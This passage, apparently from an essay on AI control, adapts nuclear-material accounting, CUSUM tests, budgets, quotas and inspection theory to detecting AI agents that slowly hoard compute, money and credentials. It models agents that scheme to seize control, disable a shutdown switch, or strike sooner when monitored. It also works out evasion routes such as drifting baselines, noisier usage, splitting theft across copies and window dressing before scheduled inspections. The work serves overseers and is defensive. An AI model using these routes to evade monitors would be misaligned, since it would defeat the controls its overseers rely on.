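Shared errors caused most of the uncertainty in the model plant, which processed 10 tonnes of plutonium a year. Avenhaus and colleagues put the standard deviation of the overall sum at 154 kg over the 60 periods, or a year and a half of operation. It would have been only 21 kg if the operators had recalibrated every instrument after each period and the stock measurements had had no lasting errors. These figures imply that a theft would have to total about 508 kg, instead of 68 kg, to be detected from the sum with 95% probability.

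### The CUSUM test, step by step

A running total has a further weakness when the theft starts late. An honest agent may, by luck, be 80 units below its baseline after ten months, and a theft that begins then must first cancel the 80 before the total even turns positive. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero. It is now a standard tool of industrial quality control, and it works like this:

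1. Start the total S at zero.
2. Each week, add the agent's excess over its baseline and subtract a fixed allowance k.
3. If the result is negative, set S back to zero.
4. If S rises above a limit h, raise the alarm.

In symbols, Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − k). With an allowance k of 2.5 and weekly excesses x of 8, −12, 15 and 6, the total S goes to 5.5, 0, 12.5 and 16. The usual allowance is half the weekly gain the overseers most want to catch, so 2.5 suits a gain of 5. An honest agent's total then tends to fall by 2.5 a week and keeps returning to zero, while the total for an agent taking 5 a week tends to rise by 2.5.

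To see how long the alarm takes, measure the evidence on a logarithmic scale. Each week's figure x changes the logarithm of the odds that the agent is taking d a week, as opposed to nothing, by (d / s²)(x − d / 2). If the agent really is taking d, the average change is d² / (2s²). Basseville and Nikiforov, in *Detection of Abrupt Changes*, show that an alarm limit of ln(g) on this scale keeps the mean time between false alarms at g weeks or more, a bound that Lorden used in 1971. Dividing the limit by the average weekly change gives the approximate delay:

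delay ≈ 2s² ln(g) / d².

Halving the weekly gain makes the delay before the alarm four times as long, so the agent takes twice as much in total. With noise of 10 units and one false alarm every 1,000 weeks (about a 5% chance per year), an agent that takes 10 units a week gets 138 units in 14 weeks. At 5 units a week, it gets 276 units in 55 weeks.

This formula is pessimistic for small gains. The true time between false alarms is then much longer than g, so the overseers could safely lower the limit. Basseville and Nikiforov also give a more accurate approximation, due to Siegmund. By that method, a CUSUM with an allowance of 2.5 and a limit of about 86 units has one false alarm per 1,000 weeks, and the averages are as follows.

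| Units taken per week | Weeks until the alarm | Total taken by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 121 |
| 5 | 31 | 155 |
| 2.5 | 95 | 238 |
| 1 | 327 | 327 |
| 0.5 | 556 | 278 |

An agent that accumulates more slowly gathers a larger total before the alarm goes off, down to a rate of about 1 unit a week. Below that rate the total shrinks, because chance alone sets off the alarm before the agent has gathered much. *Sequential Methods to Detect Material Losses* (1988) proposes choosing tests by the largest amount that an adversary can expect to take before detection, which is the highest figure in a column like the last one. This measure is more useful than the detection delay to overseers worried about a hoard.

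The worst figure, 327 units, is an average, not a maximum, and roughly one agent in twenty would last three times as long and take about a thousand units. At 1 unit a week, the alarm is also largely a matter of chance. After 327 weeks an honest agent's accounts would have a standard deviation of about 180 units, so an investigator who had only the totals might well dismiss the alarm and reset the counter. Detection alone therefore sets no firm limit on what a patient agent can gather, and overseers who need one have to impose a cap.

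### Checking at any time

Computers can check an agent's total every minute, but frequent checks make the false-alarm rate harder to control. The limit of 119 units is correct for one test at the end of the year. If overseers recalculate the limit each week and test the total against it, the chance of flagging an honest agent at some point rises well above 5% and approaches certainty over the years. A CUSUM also flags every honest agent eventually, but its designers can choose how often this happens.

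Robbins and his co-workers developed a test around 1970 that removes this problem. Statisticians call it a power-one test, because its chance of detecting any steady gain approaches one. Avenhaus and colleagues give a version of it in which the overseers raise the alarm if the total after i weeks is further from zero than

s × √((i + m)(ln(i / m + 1) − 2 ln α)).

α is the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if the checks go on forever, and m sets when the limit is tightest. The limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of time. The total taken by a steady theft grows in proportion to time, so it must eventually cross the limit.

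The test can take a long time to detect small, steady gains. With α at 5% and m at 7, a value that suits a period of about a year, the limit after 52 weeks is 219 units, compared with 119 for a single test. An agent that takes 5 units a week crosses the limit after about 38 weeks, but one that takes 1 unit a week crosses it after about 21 years, having taken about 1,100 units. The guarantee also depends on errors averaging out to zero. If the baseline is slightly too low, the test will eventually flag an honest agent.

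### When the noise is uncertainty about need

A plutonium plant has to measure what it holds, with some error, but the overseers of an AI agent can often read its bank balance to the cent and its computing time to the second. Their noise comes from not knowing how much the work required. Two honest attempts at the same job may use very different amounts of compute because one of them followed a dead end. Reducing this noise requires a better estimate of the job rather than a better meter. If overseers could halve the noise, say by running a sample of jobs several times to learn what resources they usually take, the 237 units would fall to 119.

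For some resources, an agent's legitimate need is certain. If an agent must hold no credentials after a job ends, a single leftover credential is a discrepancy, and finding it takes no statistical test. The same is true of the two dollars that the agent in the opening case kept in its payment account after each job. Statistical tests matter for the resources an agent consumes while working, because waste, bad luck and theft look the same on the bill.

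The nuclear model fits AI agents poorly in two ways. Measurement errors at a plant are roughly normally distributed, but an agent's honest use probably includes an occasional enormous job. A limit based on a normal distribution would produce too many false alarms, and a limit loose enough to allow for such jobs would miss more theft. An agent can also influence the noise. If overseers estimate the noise from the agent's own record, the agent could double the total it can hide by deliberately making its ordinary use twice as erratic.

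### Baselines that the agent can move

The baseline is an estimate. If overseers average an agent's use over 25 honest weeks with noise of 10 units, the result is typically wrong by 10 / √25 = 2 units a week. If they keep that baseline fixed, the same error recurs every week. This is the shared bias in the earlier table, and it raises the year's figure from 237 units to 416. Averaging over 100 honest weeks would lower it to 292, provided the agent's work stayed the same for that long.

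Because work changes, overseers will want to update the baseline, but the agent's own gains can then become part of it. Suppose the baseline is the average of the previous 12 weeks, and the agent begins to take 5 units a week. The monitor records an excess of 5 units in the first week, a little less in the second, and none from the thirteenth week on, because the average then includes the full 5 units. The recorded excess totals 32.5 units, while the agent takes 260 units a year. If the agent instead raises its takings from zero by half a unit every week, the recorded excess never exceeds 3.25 units a week, yet the agent takes 689 units in a year. RATION, whose limits come from past harmless runs, avoids this problem only if someone has established that those runs were harmless.

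Avenhaus and colleagues used the model plant to compare a fixed standard with a moving one. They ran CUSUM tests on the raw balances and on adjusted balances, from which they had subtracted whatever the earlier balances predicted. The adjustment removes a lasting bias because the earlier balances predict it. When a theft of 50 kg began in the twenty-first of the 60 periods and ran to the end, the adjusted test caught it 99.9% of the time and the raw test 9.4%. When the same 50 kg was spread almost evenly over all 60 periods, the adjusted test caught it 5.3% of the time, hardly more than its false-alarm rate of 5%.

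In another of their cases, the theft began in the first period and stopped after the fortieth. The adjusted test had little chance of raising an alarm until the theft stopped, because that was the first change in the record. An agent that hoards from its first day of work would be just as hard to catch by comparing it with its own past. Its overseers would need an outside standard, such as the cost of the same jobs when people or a different model do them.

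Such adjustments also require good estimates of how large the errors are and how they depend on one another. Burr and Hamada (2014), in *Smoothing and Time Series Modeling of Nuclear Material Accounting Data*, found that modest mistakes in those estimates did little harm overall across many idealised facilities, but could do more in a particular one. Similarly, a company that calibrated its monitor on a thousand agents might have the right false-alarm rate overall but a badly wrong one for an agent that does unusual work.

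### False alarms over many agents

A 5% yearly false-alarm rate is acceptable for one agent, but a company with 1,000 agents would get about 50 false alarms a year, or about one a week. If one of those agents is taking 237 units a year, it will probably set off an alarm too, mixed in with the 50 false ones. The company can tolerate a high false-alarm rate only if a second check takes little work, such as comparing the credentials an agent holds with the jobs it has open. Avenhaus likewise assumes that an alarm leads to further inquiry before anyone accuses the operator.

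The alternative is to raise the limits. To keep the yearly chance of any false alarm among 1,000 honest agents at 5%, the company must raise each agent's yearly limit from 119 units to 280. An agent can then take 399 units before its chance of detection reaches 95%. The limit less than triples for a thousandfold increase in agents because the bell curve has thin tails. If very large honest jobs are even slightly common, the limits must be much higher.

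Agents that share aims could divide a theft among themselves as well as over time. The argument for the plain sum applies here too, so the best test is the total for all the agents together. If the noise is independent across agents, the yearly total for 1,000 agents has a standard deviation of about 2,280 units. The company could then detect a combined theft of 7,500 units with 95% probability. That is an average of 7.5 units per agent, far too little to show up in any single account. But copies of one model that do similar work probably share the errors in their baselines. If the baseline is typically wrong by 2 units a week, in the same direction for every agent, the theft would have to average about 342 units per agent for the company to detect it with the same probability.

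## How budgets and quotas can be built

A budget or quota sets a firm limit on what a patient agent can gather, which detection alone does not. Software keeps a count and refuses further requests once the count reaches a set number, so overseers don't have to judge whether the agent is honest. They still have to decide what to count, and a poor choice can leave the agent almost as free as before.

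### What an agent can hold after a year

A rate limit caps how much an agent can take in a given period, such as ten units a day. An expiring grant also sets a date when each amount lapses. A stock cap limits what the agent may hold or reach at one time, however slowly it accumulated those resources. A lifetime budget limits total use and never refills automatically. The table shows the most a patient agent could hold under each if it took everything allowed.

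| Limit | One agent, 1 year | One agent, 10 years | 100 copies with separate limits, 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit of 10 units a day | 3,650 | 36,500 | 365,000 |
| 10 units a day, each expiring after 30 days | 300 | 300 | 30,000 |
| Stock cap of 300 units | 300 | 300 | 30,000 |
| Lifetime budget of 1,000 units | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

If the overseers put all 100 copies under one joint limit, the copies together can hold no more than a single agent could.

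Only the plain rate limit lets the total grow indefinitely. It prevents a sudden seizure of resources, but a patient agent can still accumulate them by waiting. If grants expire, the total levels off at the daily grant multiplied by the number of days each grant lasts. If each credential in the opening case expired after 30 days, the agent would never have more than about 86, instead of a thousand after a year. This works only if the agent cannot renew its own credentials.

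Expiring grants and stock caps also have a gap, because they limit how much an agent holds at one time but not how much it uses over time. An agent could use its ten chip-hours a day to train a private model. After a year, it would have no stored chip-hours, but it would have a model trained with 3,650 of them. A lifetime budget closes this gap by limiting total use, but honest work also counts against it. An agent that uses eight units a day for honest work would exhaust a 1,000-unit budget in 125 days.

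A patient agent can hide only the part of its allowance that honest work leaves unused. If the limit is ten units a day and the work needs eight, the agent can put aside two a day. Under the plain rate limit, that adds up to 730 units in a year. If the grants expire after 30 days, the agent can hold at most 60 saved units at any one time.

### What to count

Overseers can count compute in chip-hours, meaning hours on one processor. Processors differ greatly in speed, so an hour on a faster one has to count for more. An idle hour on a rented chip can't be saved, so an agent can store compute only as prepaid credit or standing access to chips. A stock cap on compute should therefore cover the chips an agent could start today, while a lifetime budget should cover the hours it has used.

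The total for money should include every account the agent can draw on, as well as prepaid balances, gift cards and unclaimed refunds. Transfers between two accounts on the overseers' list cancel out, but a payment to an unlisted account looks like an ordinary purchase, so having a complete list matters more than the exact ceiling.

Some credentials open far more than others, so overseers should count the systems an agent can reach rather than the keys it holds. If a key opens a password store, and the store holds keys to the mail server and the payroll, that one key reaches three systems. A second key to the mail server adds nothing. Some permissions are more dangerous together than separately. For example, an agent that can both register suppliers and approve payments can pay itself. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a design for limiting the authority that AI agents pass to one another, includes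 one ceiling for combinations across domains and another for cumulative "blast radius", the engineers' term for how much damage a failure could do.

Influence has no agreed unit, and every substitute has an obvious fault. Overseers could count the people an agent writes to, but most of them may ignore it, and any simple count gives a finance director who trusts the agent the same weight as any other employee. Overseers could also track the share of the agent's requests that managers approve unchanged, but that share also rises when the agent gets better at its job. Managers who spend less time on each approval may trust the agent more, or they may be busier. A proper comparison would need a group of similar people who never dealt with the agent, and few companies have one.

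Setting a separate limit for each resource is practical. In *EverMine*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents that searched for trading signals and gave each run several limits, including 10 dollars of model use, 16 core-hours of processor time, ten million tokens (word fragments) of output and 48 hours of activity. New research stopped when a run reached any of its limits.

### Conversion and a common unit

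Separate ceilings do not stop an agent from converting one resource into another. Suppose an agent may hold $300 and 300 chip-hours, and a chip-hour costs $2. If it fills both allowances, it holds $900 worth of resources. It can also use the chip-hours to do paid work for an outsider, then spend the money on something overseers don't track. Overseers could set a single dollar ceiling for everything with a price, but the most dangerous acquisitions may be free. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, a permitted server came with an administrator's credential.

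Attainable utility preservation, a proposal from 2018, uses the agent's ability to achieve goals as the common unit. It works roughly as follows:

1. Take a range of possible goals, including ones the agent does not have.
2. Estimate how well the agent could achieve each goal after a given action, and how well it could if it did nothing instead.
3. Take a weighted average of the differences, counting losses of ability as well as gains.
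4. Divide the result by the figure for some tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip.
5. Charge the action that many units against a budget of N units, and lower the agent's valuation of its plan in proportion.

The agent values any plan between 0 and 1, and the penalty for using the whole budget is 1, so no plan that exceeds the budget is worthwhile. In one example, an agent expects a 95% chance that a person will switch it off. Disabling the switch would change its ability to achieve each of three goals by 0.95. The reference action scores 0.5, so disabling the switch would use 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 units of a one-unit budget, and the agent leaves the switch alone.

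This method suits slow accumulation well. A credential that opens many systems incurs a large charge even if it is free, because it makes many goals easier to achieve. The agent cannot lower the total charge by splitting a gain into small steps, and it cannot cancel past charges later. The account resets only at the end of an epoch, which could last a hundred years.

The weak point of such a budget is its unit, which is the measured effect of a trivial action such as making a paperclip. If that action happens to have large effects, the unit is too big and the budget allows too much. Taking the smallest nonzero figure from fifty trivial actions reduces this risk, but doesn't settle how many units a useful job needs. The suggested procedure is to start with a tiny budget and raise it until the agent becomes useful, which depends on people stopping there. The method has worked in small grid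 worlds, where the designer can list the goals and the agent can predict what its actions will do. A language-model agent does not choose its actions by maximising an explicit score, so its overseers would have no score from which to subtract a penalty for impact. They would have to estimate the penalty from outside the agent and block the action themselves.

### Adding up risks

Dollars and chip-hours can be added up, but risks are harder to total, especially when an agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Statisticians faced this problem when protecting personal data. One answer from a hospital database, with random noise added, reveals little about any patient, but thousands of answers together may reveal a lot. Differential privacy gives each answer a number, ε, and guarantees that the answer changes the odds of any guess about one patient by a factor of at most e^ε.

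The simplest total is the sum. For 10,000 answers with ε = 0.01 each, it is 100, too large to promise anything. A more advanced bound uses the fact that the revealing and unrevealing answers partly cancel, much as independent errors do over a year of weekly balances. For k answers it gives

ε(e^ε − 1)k + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)),

where δ is a small chance that the bound fails. With δ at one in a million, the total is 6.3 instead of 100.

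The advanced bound holds only if the analyst fixes the number of questions and the ε of each one in advance. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) proves that when the analyst chooses these along the way, the plain sum is still valid but the advanced formula, applied to the final choices, may not be. The paper introduces two replacements. A privacy filter takes a budget at the start and halts the questions before the total exceeds it. A privacy odometer has no preset budget and reports a running total that, with high probability, is never too low. A filter can match the advanced bound up to a constant factor, but the paper proves that any odometer must sometimes do slightly worse.

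Later designs differ in the information they use. According to *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (2026), the odometers of 2016 calculate the privacy loss of each step from the procedure the analyst ran, while a more recent Bayesian odometer also uses the answers the procedure produced.

Overseers of AI agents would face the same choice if they budgeted for risk, for example the chance that each grant of access leads to a leak. Adding up the worst cases is safe, but it uses up the budget faster than assuming that bad luck averages out over many grants. That assumption can be false if an agent chooses each request based on the last result. An odometer would suit overseers who cannot say in advance what a job will need, since it gives them a reliable total without requiring them to set a limit first.

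### Budgets for tasks and sub-agents

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) presents a budget system for language-model agents. Each contract lists the agent's inputs, expected outputs, permitted tools, resource limits, duration, success criteria and stopping conditions. The limits might be 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and five dollars. A monitor outside the agent totals its resource use after every action and halts the agent when it reaches any limit. The monitor cannot interrupt a call to the language model, because the token count is known only when the call ends. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it.

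Ye and Tan, who wanted to prevent runaway costs, describe two agents that spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and cost their company 47,000 dollars. A contract would have stopped the exchange quickly. But contracts, like RATION's totals, start afresh with each job. In the opening case, a budget of five dollars a job would allow 5,000 dollars a year, with ample room for the two dollars the agent keeps from each job. The monitor would also record those two dollars as spending.

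An agent that can create sub-agents could multiply its allowance unless their budgets come out of its own. Suppose an agent with 300 units keeps 60 and gives 80 to each of three sub-agents. If each sub-agent stays within 80, including everything it delegates, the four together stay within 300. The same reasoning applies at every level, so the whole tree stays within the top agent's budget. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this by induction, and the proof holds no matter how often agents retry failed work. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, enforces the rule by deducting every sub-agent's spending from its parent's budget. It also requires a person to sign for each new sub-agent.

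Real networks can break the rule by accident. A parent may give a sub-agent 100 units, hear nothing, assume it has crashed, and reassign the 100 to another. If the first sub-agent was only slow, the two end up spending 200. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes this failure and proposes counting uncertain spending against the budget until its outcome is known. The paper also cites a collection of 63 budget overruns in working systems. An agent that understood this failure could cause such delays on purpose.

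### Who the total belongs to

Most of these designs tie the total to something short-lived, such as a single session in *Bounded Agents*. *FactGate* (2026), a gateway that counts how much company data AI agents have seen, instead keeps one ledger for an original task and every task descended from it, so a new worker gets no fresh allowance. But a second original task for the same user starts a separate ledger, and so does a new edition of the data. Separate allowances can add up quickly, as they did by design in Li and colleagues' experiments. The researchers copied each of six runs, which had $10 limits, into eight continuations with $3 each, so a run and its copies could spend $34 in total.

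If overseers worry that copies of a model share aims, they should count the copies' resources together. They can add up the excess, meaning whatever remains after each copy's expected needs, and cap that sum. A single cap on all working resources would be unworkable for a popular model, because a hundred copies doing a hundred jobs need a hundred times the compute. Leftover credentials and private bank balances require no estimate of expected needs, so a joint cap on them of 300, or even zero, would hinder nobody.

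Replacing a model causes a similar problem. If the new version takes over the old one's accounts, files and logins but its total starts at zero, those resources are no longer counted. The overseers could revoke everything at the changeover, or take an inventory and count it toward the new model's total. They can take the inventory without knowing whether the new model shares the old one's aims.

A company can combine totals only for the agents it controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides deployments into three tiers: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. A model's developer may see how thousands of customers use it, but not their bank accounts or cloud servers, and each customer sees only its own accounts. Even within one company,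 combined accounting raises questions of responsibility. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) considers a company-wide budget for rule violations and finds no settled answer on how a sub-agent's violations should count towards it.

### A legal rate limit on control

Australian company law limits how fast an investor can gain influence, measured in votes. Under the *Corporations Act 2001*, an investor generally cannot exceed 20% of the votes in a listed company without a takeover bid or another approved procedure. An exception, headed "3% creep in 6 months", lets an investor that has had at least 19% throughout the past six months buy more, as long as its resulting share of the votes is no more than three percentage points higher than it was six months earlier.

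An investor that has held 20% for half a year can therefore go to 23% at once, reach 50% with its tenth purchase four and a half years later, and pass 50% after five years. It may have control long before that. *Regulatory Guide 6* (2026), from the Australian companies regulator ASIC, notes that practical control can pass well below a majority. The law allows creeping because a gradual and open change gives other shareholders time to make informed decisions. A rate limit on an AI agent would have the same justification, but it would help little if nobody used the time to decide whether to intervene.

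Some details of the rule would carry over well. The six-month comparison moves forward every day, so the investor has no fixed reset date to exploit. The law adds the votes of an investor's associates to its own, much as overseers might add together the totals of an agent's copies. Shares that the investor gained by another permitted route also count towards the 3%. ASIC may challenge purchases by an investor that failed to disclose its holdings. A less attractive feature is that the rule compares holdings and doesn't count the amount bought. In ASIC's own example, a shareholder with 19.9% falls to 19.0% when the company issues new shares, and may later buy 3.9% at once. Similarly, an agent that returned some resources early in the period could take more later.

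da Silva Rosa, Kingsbury and Yermack (2015), in *Evaluating Creeping Acquisitions*, went through about 50,000 shareholding notices from 2003 to 2013 and found 242 cases of creeping. The typical investor gained only three percentage points in all. The businessman James Packer, however, went from 37% of the gaming company Crown in 2009 to 50% in 2012. Votes also turned out to be an incomplete measure of influence, since about 65% of the creeping investors already had a seat on the company's board. da Silva Rosa and colleagues saw no pressing reason to change the rule. But investors have to report only changes of at least 1%, and the study left out cases made up entirely of smaller steps, so it might have missed the most patient investors.

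Britain used to have a slower version, which let investors above a 30% threshold add 1% a year. At that rate an investor would need twenty years to go from 30% to half the votes. Britain abolished the allowance in 1998, after the American company Emerson Electric had used it to take control of Astec, a maker of power supplies. The abolition in effect turned the rate limit above 30% into a cap on the total stake.

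### Tight limits and loose ones

The main objection to budgets is that one tight enough to give much protection also stops useful work. In Ye and Tan's largest test, agents wrote and revised solutions to 70 programming problems, once with a contract and once without. The contracts cut average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461. The agents solved 60.0% of the problems without contracts and 52.9% with them. Ye and Tan report that this difference is not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of about that size. The contracts also halved the permitted number of revisions, so the token budget may not have caused the difference.

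Part of the conflict comes from judging use over short periods. Suppose honest work needs an average of eight units a day, with a standard deviation of two, and each day's use is independent of the others. If overseers set each limit two standard deviations above the average for its period, the results are as follows.

| Period of the limit | Limit | How often it stops honest work | Average room to hide in a year |
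|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 | 8 days a year | 1,460 |
| 30 days | 262 | once in 4 years | 267 |
| 1 year | 2,996 | once in 44 years | 76 |

Longer periods are better on both counts, because busy and quiet days partly cancel out. The yearly limit would let an agent take almost 3,000 units on the first day, so overseers need a looser daily limit as well. They also need a good estimate of how much honest work uses on an average day. If it actually took 8.5 units a day, the yearly limit would halt it about twelve days before the end of the year.

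When a limit stops honest work, somebody can review the case and renew the budget. An agent that uses eight units a day would exhaust a lifetime budget of 1,000 about three times a year. A company with 100 such agents would have 292 reviews a year, or five to six a week. That is manageable, but if reviewers approve every request, the lifetime budget becomes a rate limit with no cap on the total. A review is more useful if it begins with an inventory of what the agent can now reach and what it used the previous budget for.

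Limits can also be graduated so that honest work rarely comes to a sudden halt. For example, software might warn the overseers at 80% of the budget, require approval at 100% and refuse everything at 150%. Evidence that an agent's work has grown is a better reason to raise its limits than a good record, because a patient agent would behave well until its limits rose.

Agents can return unused grants without harming any work once nobody needs the resources. Ye and Tan put unused budget into a pool that other agents can draw from. This helps agents with hard tasks, but an agent that kept drawing on the pool could collect what others had saved. Returning unused budget to the overseers avoids that problem. An agent that wants to hoard must then disguise its gains as work expenses, which leaves invoices and logs that someone can check.

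### What platforms and standards offer in 2026

Ye and Tan compared eight widely used frameworks for building agents, including those from OpenAI, Google and Amazon. All eight can limit how many steps an agent takes and how long it runs. Seven fully support token limits, and four fully support rate limits. According to Ye and Tan, none offers budgets in money or keeps sub-agents' budgets within their parent's. Separate products for managing language models track spending, send alerts and limit rates, but they do so for a whole organisation. The comparison dates from January 2026, and such products change quickly.

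Ye and Tan found that two common technical standards, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, do not define how much an agent may consume. The first connects models to tools, and the second lets agents from different makers find and work with each other. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government in August 2026, list agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. Until organisations can recognise the same agent under different accounts, they cannot keep a joint total of what it consumes.

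## How monitoring changes when an agent acts

An agent that knows about a limit or an alarm can change its plans in response. It might give up its scheme, gather resources more slowly, or try to seize control earlier. Whether acting on running totals makes overseers safer therefore depends on how the agent responds as well as on how much they detect.

### Deterrence and hastening

The same monitor can deter one agent from striking and lead another to strike sooner. In the invented case used for the waiting rule, the agent strikes after about 18 periods with an 83% chance of success, and its plan is worth 0.58 of the prize. Suppose overseers start reviewing running totals, which raises r + h, the discount rate plus the hazard of waiting, from 0.02 to 0.10. As with goal decay of the same size, the agent then waits only about 7 periods and succeeds half the time. Its plan is then worth 0.25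 of the prize.

The effect on an agent depends on C, the value it places on cooperating honestly from now on, measured on the same scale. An agent with C above 0.58 would never have started, even without monitoring. If C is between 0.25 and 0.58, monitoring deters the agent by making the plan worse than cooperating. If C is below 0.25, the agent still makes an attempt, but a hurried and weaker one.

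Monitoring deters fewer agents if it starts late. Suppose overseers announce it in period 10, when the agent already has a 63% chance of success. The agent no longer gains by waiting, so it strikes at once if C is below 0.63. Every agent that began the plan has C below 0.58, so all of them strike, including those that the same monitoring would have deterred at the start. In this example, monitoring announced after about nine periods deters no agents. Overseers who suspect a hoard should therefore take the resources back before they announce new controls.

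The comparison so far leaves out the ordinary rewards an agent collects while it prepares. Suppose the agent receives the same rewards as an honest agent until it strikes or loses its opportunity, and that r + h stays at 0.02 for honest agents. Without monitoring, the agent then gives up nothing by preparing, and any agent with C below 1 will eventually make an attempt. With monitoring, only agents with C below about 0.28 will. Counting these rewards makes monitoring look considerably better, because under monitoring an agent that gathers resources risks losing its ordinary rewards.

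That benefit disappears if honest agents face the extra risk too. If the developer replaces all its agents more often, whatever they have done, r + h rises to 0.10 for every agent. Cooperation that was worth 0.4 is now worth 0.08, because the agent expects it to last a fifth as long, and the agent makes its attempt after about 8 periods instead of 23. An agent that valued cooperation at 1.5, more than success, would never have made an attempt. Frequent replacement cuts that value to 0.3, and the agent now makes its attempt after 10 or 11 periods. Replacement does remove many agents before they act, but in this model it deters none of them and gives some that would have kept cooperating a reason to make an attempt.

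False alarms do similar damage. Avenhaus describes the inspection of a nuclear plant as a game in which the operator gains d from an undetected theft, loses b if the inspector detects it, and loses f if the inspector wrongly accuses an honest operator. If α is the chance of a false alarm, honesty is the better choice when the chance of detection exceeds

(d + fα) / (b + d).

With d = 10, b = 30 and f = 20, detection must be above 27.5% to deter theft when the false-alarm rate is 5%, and above 40% when the false-alarm rate is 30%.

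Overseers can also raise C directly. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* recommends giving an AI the things it wants that are easy to provide, for as long as nobody catches it undermining its developers' control. The main example is an AI that wants a high reward score and does not care whether the developer uses the resulting update. It would not give up a guaranteed score of 1 for any gamble with more than a 1% chance of 0. It would rebel only if its chance of success exceeded roughly 0.99 times its confidence that the developer will keep giving it the reward. If it is 80% confident, it needs about a 79% chance of success.

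The proposal has weaknesses that directly affect when an AI acts. An AI may overestimate its chances, or doubt the promise just when the developer stops depending on its trust. It may also have ambitions that no small payment would satisfy, and satisfying its other wants could leave those ambitions in control of its behaviour. It is also hard to find out what an AI wants. In the essay's trial of the procedure, a Claude model generally denied having preferences of its own.

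### What the risk depends on

Monitoring can raise the hazard of waiting, but the risk it creates for an agent may also depend on the size of each gain, the stock of resources the agent holds, or the final act. To compare these risks, suppose the agent can gather at most one unit of resources per period, and that x units give it a success chance of 1 − e^(−0.1x). Without monitoring, this is the same invented case as before. Each row of the table adds one kind of risk, strong enough to roughly halve the plan's value.

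| What the added risk depends on | Example | Attempt after | Chance of success | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added risk | – | 18 periods | 83% | 0.58 |
| Elapsed time | 8% per period | 7 periods | 50% | 0.25 |
| Size of each gain | 8% per period at full speed, 2% at half speed | 16 periods | 56% | 0.29 |
| Stock held | 2% per period for each unit held | 6 periods | 43% | 0.28 |
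| The final act | Overseers block half of all attempts | 18 periods | 42% | 0.29 |

Each type of detection risk lowers the plan's value by about the same amount, but the agent responds very differently to each. When the risk depends on elapsed time, the agent makes its attempt sooner, because that is the only way to reduce the risk. When the risk depends on the size of each gain, the agent gathers resources at half speed and makes its attempt with 8 units instead of 18. Quadrupling that risk would halve its speed again and move the attempt to about period 19. Alarms on large gains therefore cause the slow accumulation that cumulative monitoring is meant to catch.

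When an agent's risk depends on how much it holds, it has a reason to hold resources only briefly. If it could gather five units a period instead of one, it would strike after about two periods with a 67% chance of success. A monitor that tracks only the agent's stock therefore needs to be paired with a limit on how fast the agent can gather resources. One advantage of this monitor is that an agent can lower its risk immediately by returning its surplus, which it cannot do under a monitor that counts elapsed time or past use.

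A defence at the final act, such as a second person who must approve any large transfer, halves the value of striking, whatever the date, so the best date to strike stays the same. It deters agents with C between 0.29 and 0.58 without making any agent strike sooner. It works even better when failure is bad for the agent. If failure is as bad for the agent as success is good, an agent whose chance of success can never reach 50% has no reason to try.

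Most real monitors combine these risks. For example, the risk from a yearly check of an agent's total use depends on both how much the agent has taken and the date. Overseers who want to avoid hastening an attempt should tie the risk to what the agent takes, as far as they can, and separately protect the systems it would need in order to strike.

### When to inspect

Economists have studied the timing of inspections mainly for misconduct that continues day after day. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality is either high or low and changes at random, though effort makes high quality more likely. The firm profits from its reputation, meaning the public's belief about its quality. A regulator can pay to inspect the firm, which reveals its current quality to everyone. The regulator commits to an inspection policy in advance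 and wants the firm to make full effort at all times.

Effort today pays off only if the quality it produces lasts until the next inspection. If T is the time until that inspection, the firm makes full effort as long as the expected value of e^(−(r + λ)T) always stays at or above a threshold q. Here r is the discount rate, λ is the rate at which quality changes, and q rises with the cost of effort. If r + λ is 1 per year and q is 0.5, scheduled inspections must come at least every 8.3 months, but random ones need to come only once a year on average. Random inspections can be less frequent because a constant chance of inspection provides just enough incentive every day. A scheduled inspection has to be close enough to motivate the firm right after the previous one, when the wait is longest, so the incentive is stronger than necessary for the rest of the cycle.

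Regulators may also want the information itself, for example to prevent an accident. An inspection soon after the last one reveals little, which favours fixed dates. When both purposes matter, Varas and colleagues find that the best policy either uses fixed dates or begins with an inspection-free period. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms, and the rest face a constant chance of inspection from then on. With the same figures and an inspection-free period of three months, the regulator would inspect 28% of the firms when the period ends.

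A company with hundreds of agents could easily follow such a policy, but whether an inspection-free period is safe depends on what the agents can undo. If an agent cannot get rid of what it takes, all of it will still be there at the next inspection. If it can return a server the day before an inspection and rent it again the day after, a fixed date encourages what Varas and colleagues call "window dressing", and surprise inspections become more useful.

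Whether scheduled or random inspections are cheaper also depends on the kind of work. Suppose an inspection reveals all past cheating and overseers end the project if they find any. When honest work tends to finish a project, as in a search for a software fault, cheating prolongs it, so a cheating agent is more likely than an honest one to still be working on a distant inspection date. Scheduled inspections are then cheaper, because many honest agents finish before they are due to be inspected. Random inspections are cheaper when cheating tends to wreck the project, as in running a power station, because a distant inspection date does little to deter a cheating agent that expects the project to end first.

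Random and scheduled inspections can differ substantially in cost. Suppose cheating for ever would be worth twice as much to the agent as honest work, and the combined rate (the rate at which projects end plus the discount rate) is twice as high with honest work as with cheating. Random inspections then cost 50% more than scheduled ones. If cheating has the higher combined rate instead, scheduled inspections cost 21% more than random ones. If the agent's behaviour doesn't affect how long the project lasts, the two cost the same.

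### What to announce

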